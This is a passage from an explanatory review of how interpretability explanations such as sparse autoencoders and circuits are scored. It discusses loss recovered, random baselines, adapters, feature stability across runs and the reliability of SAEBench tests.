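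Madsen and colleagues describe the penalty as a "small, fixed" offset, but the offset is a difference between scaling exponents. For ordinary models, the loss fell in proportion to compute to the power −0.060 without the concept module and −0.070 with it. If both trends held, a thousandfold increase in compute would lower the interpretable model's loss by 7% relative to the other's, so the gap in nats would not be fixed. They attribute some of the steeper trend to their smallest models, which the module handicaps because it makes up so much of their size. It accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, but only 4% with an 8-billion-parameter one. There is good evidence that the penalty doesn't grow with scale over this range, but the exponents alone don't give its size.

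Their fits also illustrate how hard it is to determine the irreducible loss. It should depend only on the text, and both kinds of model learned from the same text, but the fits gave 1.86 nats for ordinary models and 1.19 for those with the concept module. For a model with a loss of 2.5 nats, adding 0.1 nats would be equivalent to cutting its training compute to 39% with the first value and 62% with the second, if b stayed at 0.155. A refit would also change b and bring the two percentages closer together.

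The group's largest model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This makes a very large penalty unlikely, but the models differ in their training text as well as their structure. The module explains only the last step of the computation, and about 12% of the measured contribution to Steerling's output still passes through the residual. The group kept the residual because removing it in a smaller trial reduced capability too much.

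## Good explanations that score badly and empty ones that score well

Loss recovered and training compute both express how much worse a network predicts with an explanation inserted. If that measurement is misleading, a better reference point won't help. A sound explanation may score badly because it gives the later layers activations unlike those that occurred in training, and an empty one may score well because something other than understanding keeps the loss low. Experiments since 2024 have tested for both problems, mostly in SAEs.

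### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether the damage from an SAE's reconstruction error depends only on the error's size. If it did, a random error of the same size would do about as much damage. Using 2 million tokens, Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original activation, and used KL divergence to measure how far each shifted the model's predictions. KL divergence detects some damage that loss misses. If an SAE changes the probabilities of other tokens but not that of the right token, loss recovered is still 100%.

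In the residual stream, the reconstructions shifted the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as far as the random points, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. When Gurnee replaced the activation at a single position, the SAE still damaged that position's prediction more than twice as much as the random point did. This suggests that the difference doesn't arise only because an SAE makes related errors at neighbouring positions, which add up, while random errors tend to cancel. Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, so reducing the reconstruction error further might not make them more faithful.

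Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argue that the random points were too easy a comparison. Activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along others, and a random error doesn't follow this pattern. They kept the size of each error but took its direction from the difference between two other activations, which were either real or randomly generated with the same pattern of variation. The damage was then generally much closer to the SAE's. At layer 6 it was nearly the same, although the results varied considerably between layers.

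The SAE's errors therefore look much less unusual than they did at first. They may still push the model towards predictions that suit another text, as resampled activations can. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from the loss of information.

Part of the error may come from the SAE itself rather than from features it hasn't learned. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) finds that a linear map of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector. The paper suggests the other half is different in kind and may include errors the SAE introduces. If those errors cause most of the added loss, the score understates how many of the network's features the SAE has found.

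Later layers may also react differently to activations built from SAE features. A small change to a real GPT-2 activation hardly affects the output, so each real activation sits on a kind of plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports no such plateaus around artificial activations made by combining SAE features in realistic ways, which suggests that errors in them affect the output more. However, these activations didn't reconstruct any particular text, so an SAE's actual reconstructions might behave better.

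### Adapting the network to the SAE

If unfamiliar inputs are the problem, briefly retraining the later layers should help, as Nanda suggested in the 2023 dialogue with Redwood. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this. They kept the SAE and the model's weights fixed and added a small trainable correction, called a low-rank adapter, to each weight matrix. A matrix W that used to compute Wx now computes

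Wx + ABx,

where A and B are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W. They trained A and B on 15 million tokens to make the model's predictions with the SAE match its predictions without it.

In Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the adapters removed 30% to 55% of the added loss, leaving between 0.01 and 0.17 nats. For a model with 0.5 nats of reducible loss, halving an added loss of 0.1 nats raises the training compute recovered from 31% to 54%.

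The gains were larger when Chen and colleagues inserted SAEs at several layers of Llama-3.1-8B at once.

| SAEs inserted | Loss without adapters | Loss with adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| 7 | 7.83 | 2.78 |
| 15 | 11.00 | 5.78 |

The loss may have recovered because the SAE had preserved the information and the later layers only had to be adapted to use it, or because the adapters learned to compute something the SAE had discarded.

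In the Gemma 2 experiments, the adapters were all in layers after the SAE. The SAE's output replaced the whole residual stream, so those layers received information about the text only through that output. The adapters could not restore information missing from it, but they could use the remaining information in new ways. For example, if an SAE kept the features for individual words but dropped the one that marks the subject as plural, an adapter could infer the plural from the words. The loss would fall, even though the SAE still lacked the feature that the original model used. With several SAEs, layers before an SAE can also learn to put information where that SAE will preserve it.

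Some of the evidence suggests that the adapters repaired damage caused by the SAE. Adapting only the layer immediately after the SAE gave 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers, so a fairly simple correction accounts for most of the improvement. The activations in later layers also moved slightly closer to those of the original model, whereas they would more likely have moved away if the adapters had mainly found a new way to reach the answer. But the loss got worse on 37% of tokens, so the adapters were not simply undoing the damage.

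Chen and colleagues also used ordinary benchmarks to measure how much accuracy a model loses when an SAE is inserted. Gemma-2-2B scored 49.3% on MMLU by itself, 44.2% with an SAE and 45.8% with the SAE and adapters. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a text, it scored 55.0%, 50.9% and 52.1%. The adapters recovered roughly 30% of the lost accuracy on both tests. With the SAE removed, the adapted model scored slightly higher than the original, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Some of the recovered accuracy could therefore come from a general improvement in the model.

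A useful control would be to fit the same adapters around an SAE with random features. If they recovered as large a share of the loss, we could infer little from that share about what the ordinary SAE had preserved. Even with this control, the result describes an altered model, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is unacceptable for some purposes.

### Interpretable features in random networks

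The simplest empty explanation is a list of the network's own neurons. It reproduces every activation exactly, so it scores 100% against any reference and recovers all of the training compute, but it doesn't make the neurons any easier to understand.

Limiting the number of active features rules out this trick, but not all others. For example, an SAE can be trained directly on the model's predictions instead of its activations. Such SAEs score better because they damage the predictions less for the same number of active features. But when Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along the features of these SAEs, the model's output changed no more than it did for ordinary SAE features.

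Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. Each SAE had 32 active features per token. A language model described 100 features from each SAE based on examples, then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in other examples had activated the feature.

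For Pythia-6.9B, the description scores overlapped between the trained and random networks, and reconstruction measures were also similar in many settings. The description scores differed more clearly in smaller models. They fell to near chance only in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared.

A random network can produce interpretable features because the text already has a sparse structure. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z records which few features are active and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

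Wx = (WD)z.

The same few features are active, but their directions have changed. If one of them represents the word "bank", an SAE may find it, and the description "responds to 'bank'" will be correct even though the network has learned nothing. The nonlinear steps in a real network complicate this account, and Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their result it explains.

These results count against reconstruction measures and automatic descriptions more than against loss recovered. A random network predicts very badly with or without an SAE, so Heap and colleagues consider loss recovered meaningless there. They found one measure that did separate trained networks from random ones, the number of different tokens a feature responds to. This number rose in later layers of trained networks, while most features in random networks still responded to only one or a few tokens.

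### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, took the opposite approach in February 2026. They kept the trained network and made parts of the SAE random. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. They tried three restrictions:

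- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random starting directions, so the SAE learns only activation thresholds and the decoder.

The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs with 73,728 features, of which about 160 were active per token. The probing test trains a classifier to recognise a concept, such as a profession, from the single most useful feature. Guessing scores 0.5. The editing test transfers feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". It checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language of Paris.

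| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues report in their summary that random SAEs scored 0.87 against 0.90 for trained ones on automatic descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. This summary is too favourable to the random SAEs, because the probing figure comes from the version with a frozen decoder and the editing figure from the version with a soft-frozen one. No restricted SAE in the table matches the trained one on every test. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across several layers, models and SAE designs, and were significantly better at probing in 21 of them and at editing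 in 20.

The soft-frozen decoder is also far from random. If r is a feature's starting direction and f is any direction at right angles to it, the SAE can learn

d = 0.8r + 0.6f.

A direction in a soft-frozen decoder can satisfy the restriction and still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature f. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a good deal about the features it needs, even though Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that its random starting directions have practically no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature.

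The frozen encoder is a better example of an empty explanation, since random directions determine what its features respond to. It did worse than the trained SAE on every test, and only about 30% of its features had descriptions that scored above 0.7. Yet its probing accuracy was 0.638, and its margin over guessing (0.5) was 62% of the trained SAE's. With tens of thousands of random detectors, some will match a concept by chance, so guessing is too low a reference point for this test.

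A more serious problem for reconstruction measures is that SAEs with the same score can recover very different numbers of true features. Korznikov and colleagues showed this using artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four SAE designs all explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, while the fourth recovered 43%. All four found mostly the common features.

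### Good scores without the same features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, but researchers can check whether two SAEs agree. In October 2026, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues reported in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* how this agreement depends on the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared them with reference SAEs of the same designs trained on 500 million. The study covered three language models and four SAE designs.

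Loss recovered hardly depended on the amount of training data. With zero ablation as the reference point, one SAE for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.993 when trained on 5 million activations and 0.995 when trained on 500 million. Results on other standard tests varied, but more data often did not improve them.

The features themselves differed much more. Ghosh and colleagues paired each feature with one in the reference SAE and counted it as shared if the encoder and decoder gave the same pairing, both with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The table compares an ordinary SAE with BatchTopK, a design that fixes the average number of active features.

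| SAE design, Gemma-2-2B | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |

What the smaller BatchTopK runs had learned was at least partly related. With 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder gave the same pairing for 67% of features. But paired features can be only loosely related. In the ordinary SAEs, for example, a feature for medical words was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code.

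The 29% figure also needs a reference point. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. If the same limit applied here, the BatchTopK SAE with 50 million activations would agree with the reference about as well as a second full-sized run. The models and SAEs differ, so this is only a rough guide, but 100% is probably not a realistic target.

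Features can also take much longer to settle than the reconstruction. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* follows SAEs trained on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but features learned from different starting points kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 passes.

Two SAEs can disagree without either being wrong, because two sets of features can describe the same activations, much as two sets of axes can describe the same map. Ghosh and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which unstable features carried little predictive information and, as groups, covered similar parts of the activation space in each run. This is reassuring for someone who uses the SAE as a whole, but not for someone who presents a single feature as a discovery about the network. For claims about single features, Ghosh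 and colleagues recommend explicitly checking that the feature reappears.

### Circuits against random connections

Circuits have done better in comparisons with random alternatives. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, from June 2026, compares each of its 75 word-copying circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections. Every circuit outperformed all 100 of its random sets. Removing the circuit left the model's accuracy at 0% in 69 cases and below 0.5% in the other six.

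The search for these circuits therefore found something that an arbitrary set of connections of the same size would lack. But the random sets were a weak baseline, because their connections didn't have to join up. In the largest model, a circuit contained about 3% of all connections, and a random 3% may contain few usable paths from input to output. A stronger baseline used the connections that a faster, gradient-based method ranked highest. In models above 160 million parameters, these sets recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for circuits of the same size. These sets could also be disconnected, which the paper gives as a reason for their poor results.

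Even if a circuit beat a strong random baseline, that wouldn't show that the intact model does the task the same way. Drori's circuits for a nonsense task would presumably beat random connections too.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* checks that its methods can detect real differences by testing them on a case with a known answer. Small transformers learned a task with two rules, and direct ablations confirmed that six of them used different components for each rule. The methods found the difference in those six. This makes it more credible that the word-copying circuits, which looked different but worked interchangeably, shared a mechanism.

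### An audit of the other tests

Since loss and reconstruction can mislead, benchmarks such as SAEBench also test what the features can do. In May 2026, Chanin examined six of these tests by repeating them on the same SAE with different random seeds and following their scores as SAEs trained. Chanin also compared the scores with the ground truth on artificial activations, though only some of the tests could run on them.

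Two tests failed badly. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. It then ablates the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation ablates the features associated with one category and checks whether this hurts recognition of that category more than recognition of others.

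For the artificial activations, Chanin built a perfect SAE out of the true features and compared it with 35 trained ones. On spurious correlation removal, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the trained ones at the usual setting of 10 ablated features. With 500 ablated features, the scores had a rank correlation of −0.64 with the quality of the SAE's feature directions, so better SAEs tended to score lower. Targeted probe perturbation scores had a correlation of about zero with that quality at the test's usual setting. On a real language model, both scores fell during training when the tests ablated 500 features.

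Probing was more reliable, especially with 113 datasets instead of the standard five. When probing uses a single feature, a difference of 0.004 between two runs is meaningful in the 113-dataset version, compared with 0.035 in the standard version. Chen and colleagues report that their adapters raised single-feature probing accuracy from 0.732 to 0.760, but that gain of 0.028 is below the threshold Chanin measured on another SAE for the same model.

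Small design changes were hard to detect even with repeated training runs. Chanin compared four similar SAE designs, each trained from three random starting points, and could distinguish them with confidence on only seven of 34 measures, four of which measured reconstruction. Reconstruction is thus among the most consistent measures of an SAE, even though good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. Replacing it with another benchmark score may lose that consistency without measuring understanding any better.

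### Judging explanations by their use

Another response is to judge an explanation by what people can do with it, rather than by deciding what percentage counts as good. A few months after the causal scrubbing research, Shlegeris said of scores such as 20% and 50%, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He would have been inclined to think an explanation scoring 95% was basically correct, but he could not tell from the actual scores whether the explanations were good enough for alignment work or too incomplete to be useful.

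Shlegeris proposed practical goals, such as using an explanation to construct inputs that make the model fail, or to tell apart two mechanisms behind the same behaviour. Researchers could still use the scrubbing score to search for explanations, but they would judge the project by whether the explanations achieved those goals. He compared this with how developers train language models to predict web text but judge them largely by whether they write well.

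By this standard, an SAE can be useful despite a large loss of training compute. Nanda had defended partial explanations on similar grounds in the 2023 dialogue. Suppose an SAE leaves GPT-4 predicting only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The SAE could still help someone stop a classifier from relying on gender, if its features for gender are good. Missing features for chess notation would lower its score but wouldn't matter for that task.

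Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used the bracket circuit they found to predict a mistake that the full model makes. The circuit therefore passed the kind of test Shlegeris had in mind, and the prediction would have been informative whatever the circuit's faithfulness score.

But one success is evidence for only one use. Chen and colleagues tested whether their adapted model was easier to steer. They strengthened a feature and checked whether text on the matching subject became more likely. They tried this with four features, including ones for Donald Trump and Covid-19. On a scale from 0 to 100, the adapted model did 0.4 to 2.5 points better on text about the chosen subject. This is some evidence that adapters help, but four features out of thousands are too few to tell much about the rest.

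Practical tests need the same controls as loss scores. In the editing test, the soft-frozen SAE did as well as the fully trained one, so a good editing result doesn't show that an SAE has found the network's own features. Spurious correlation removal, which resembles a practical task, ranked a perfect SAE below many imperfect ones.

The more demanding comparison is with simpler methods, and SAEs have often lost it. Chanin summarises three results from 2025:

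- Kantamneni and colleagues found that plain logistic regression recognised concepts better than classifiers built on SAE features, even with little data, wrong labels or a change in the type of text.
- Wu and colleagues found that prompting steered models better than SAE features did. So did adding the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts.
- A Google DeepMind team that included Nanda reported similar disappointments on a safety-related task and announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

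These results are good evidence against using SAEs where a simpler method is available, but weaker evidence about whether SAEs can help find things nobody has thought to look for. Logistic regression needs labelled examples of a concept, so someone must already have the concept in mind, whereas an SAE produces a list of features without needing labels. Researchers could test this use by hiding an unusual behaviour in a model and comparing how often people find it with and without an SAE.

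Even that test would cover only the behaviours researchers chose to hide. Added loss covers everything the network predicts on the test text, including abilities no practical test has targeted. Greenblatt's worry about what the missing loss might hide therefore still applies to an explanation that has proved useful elsewhere.
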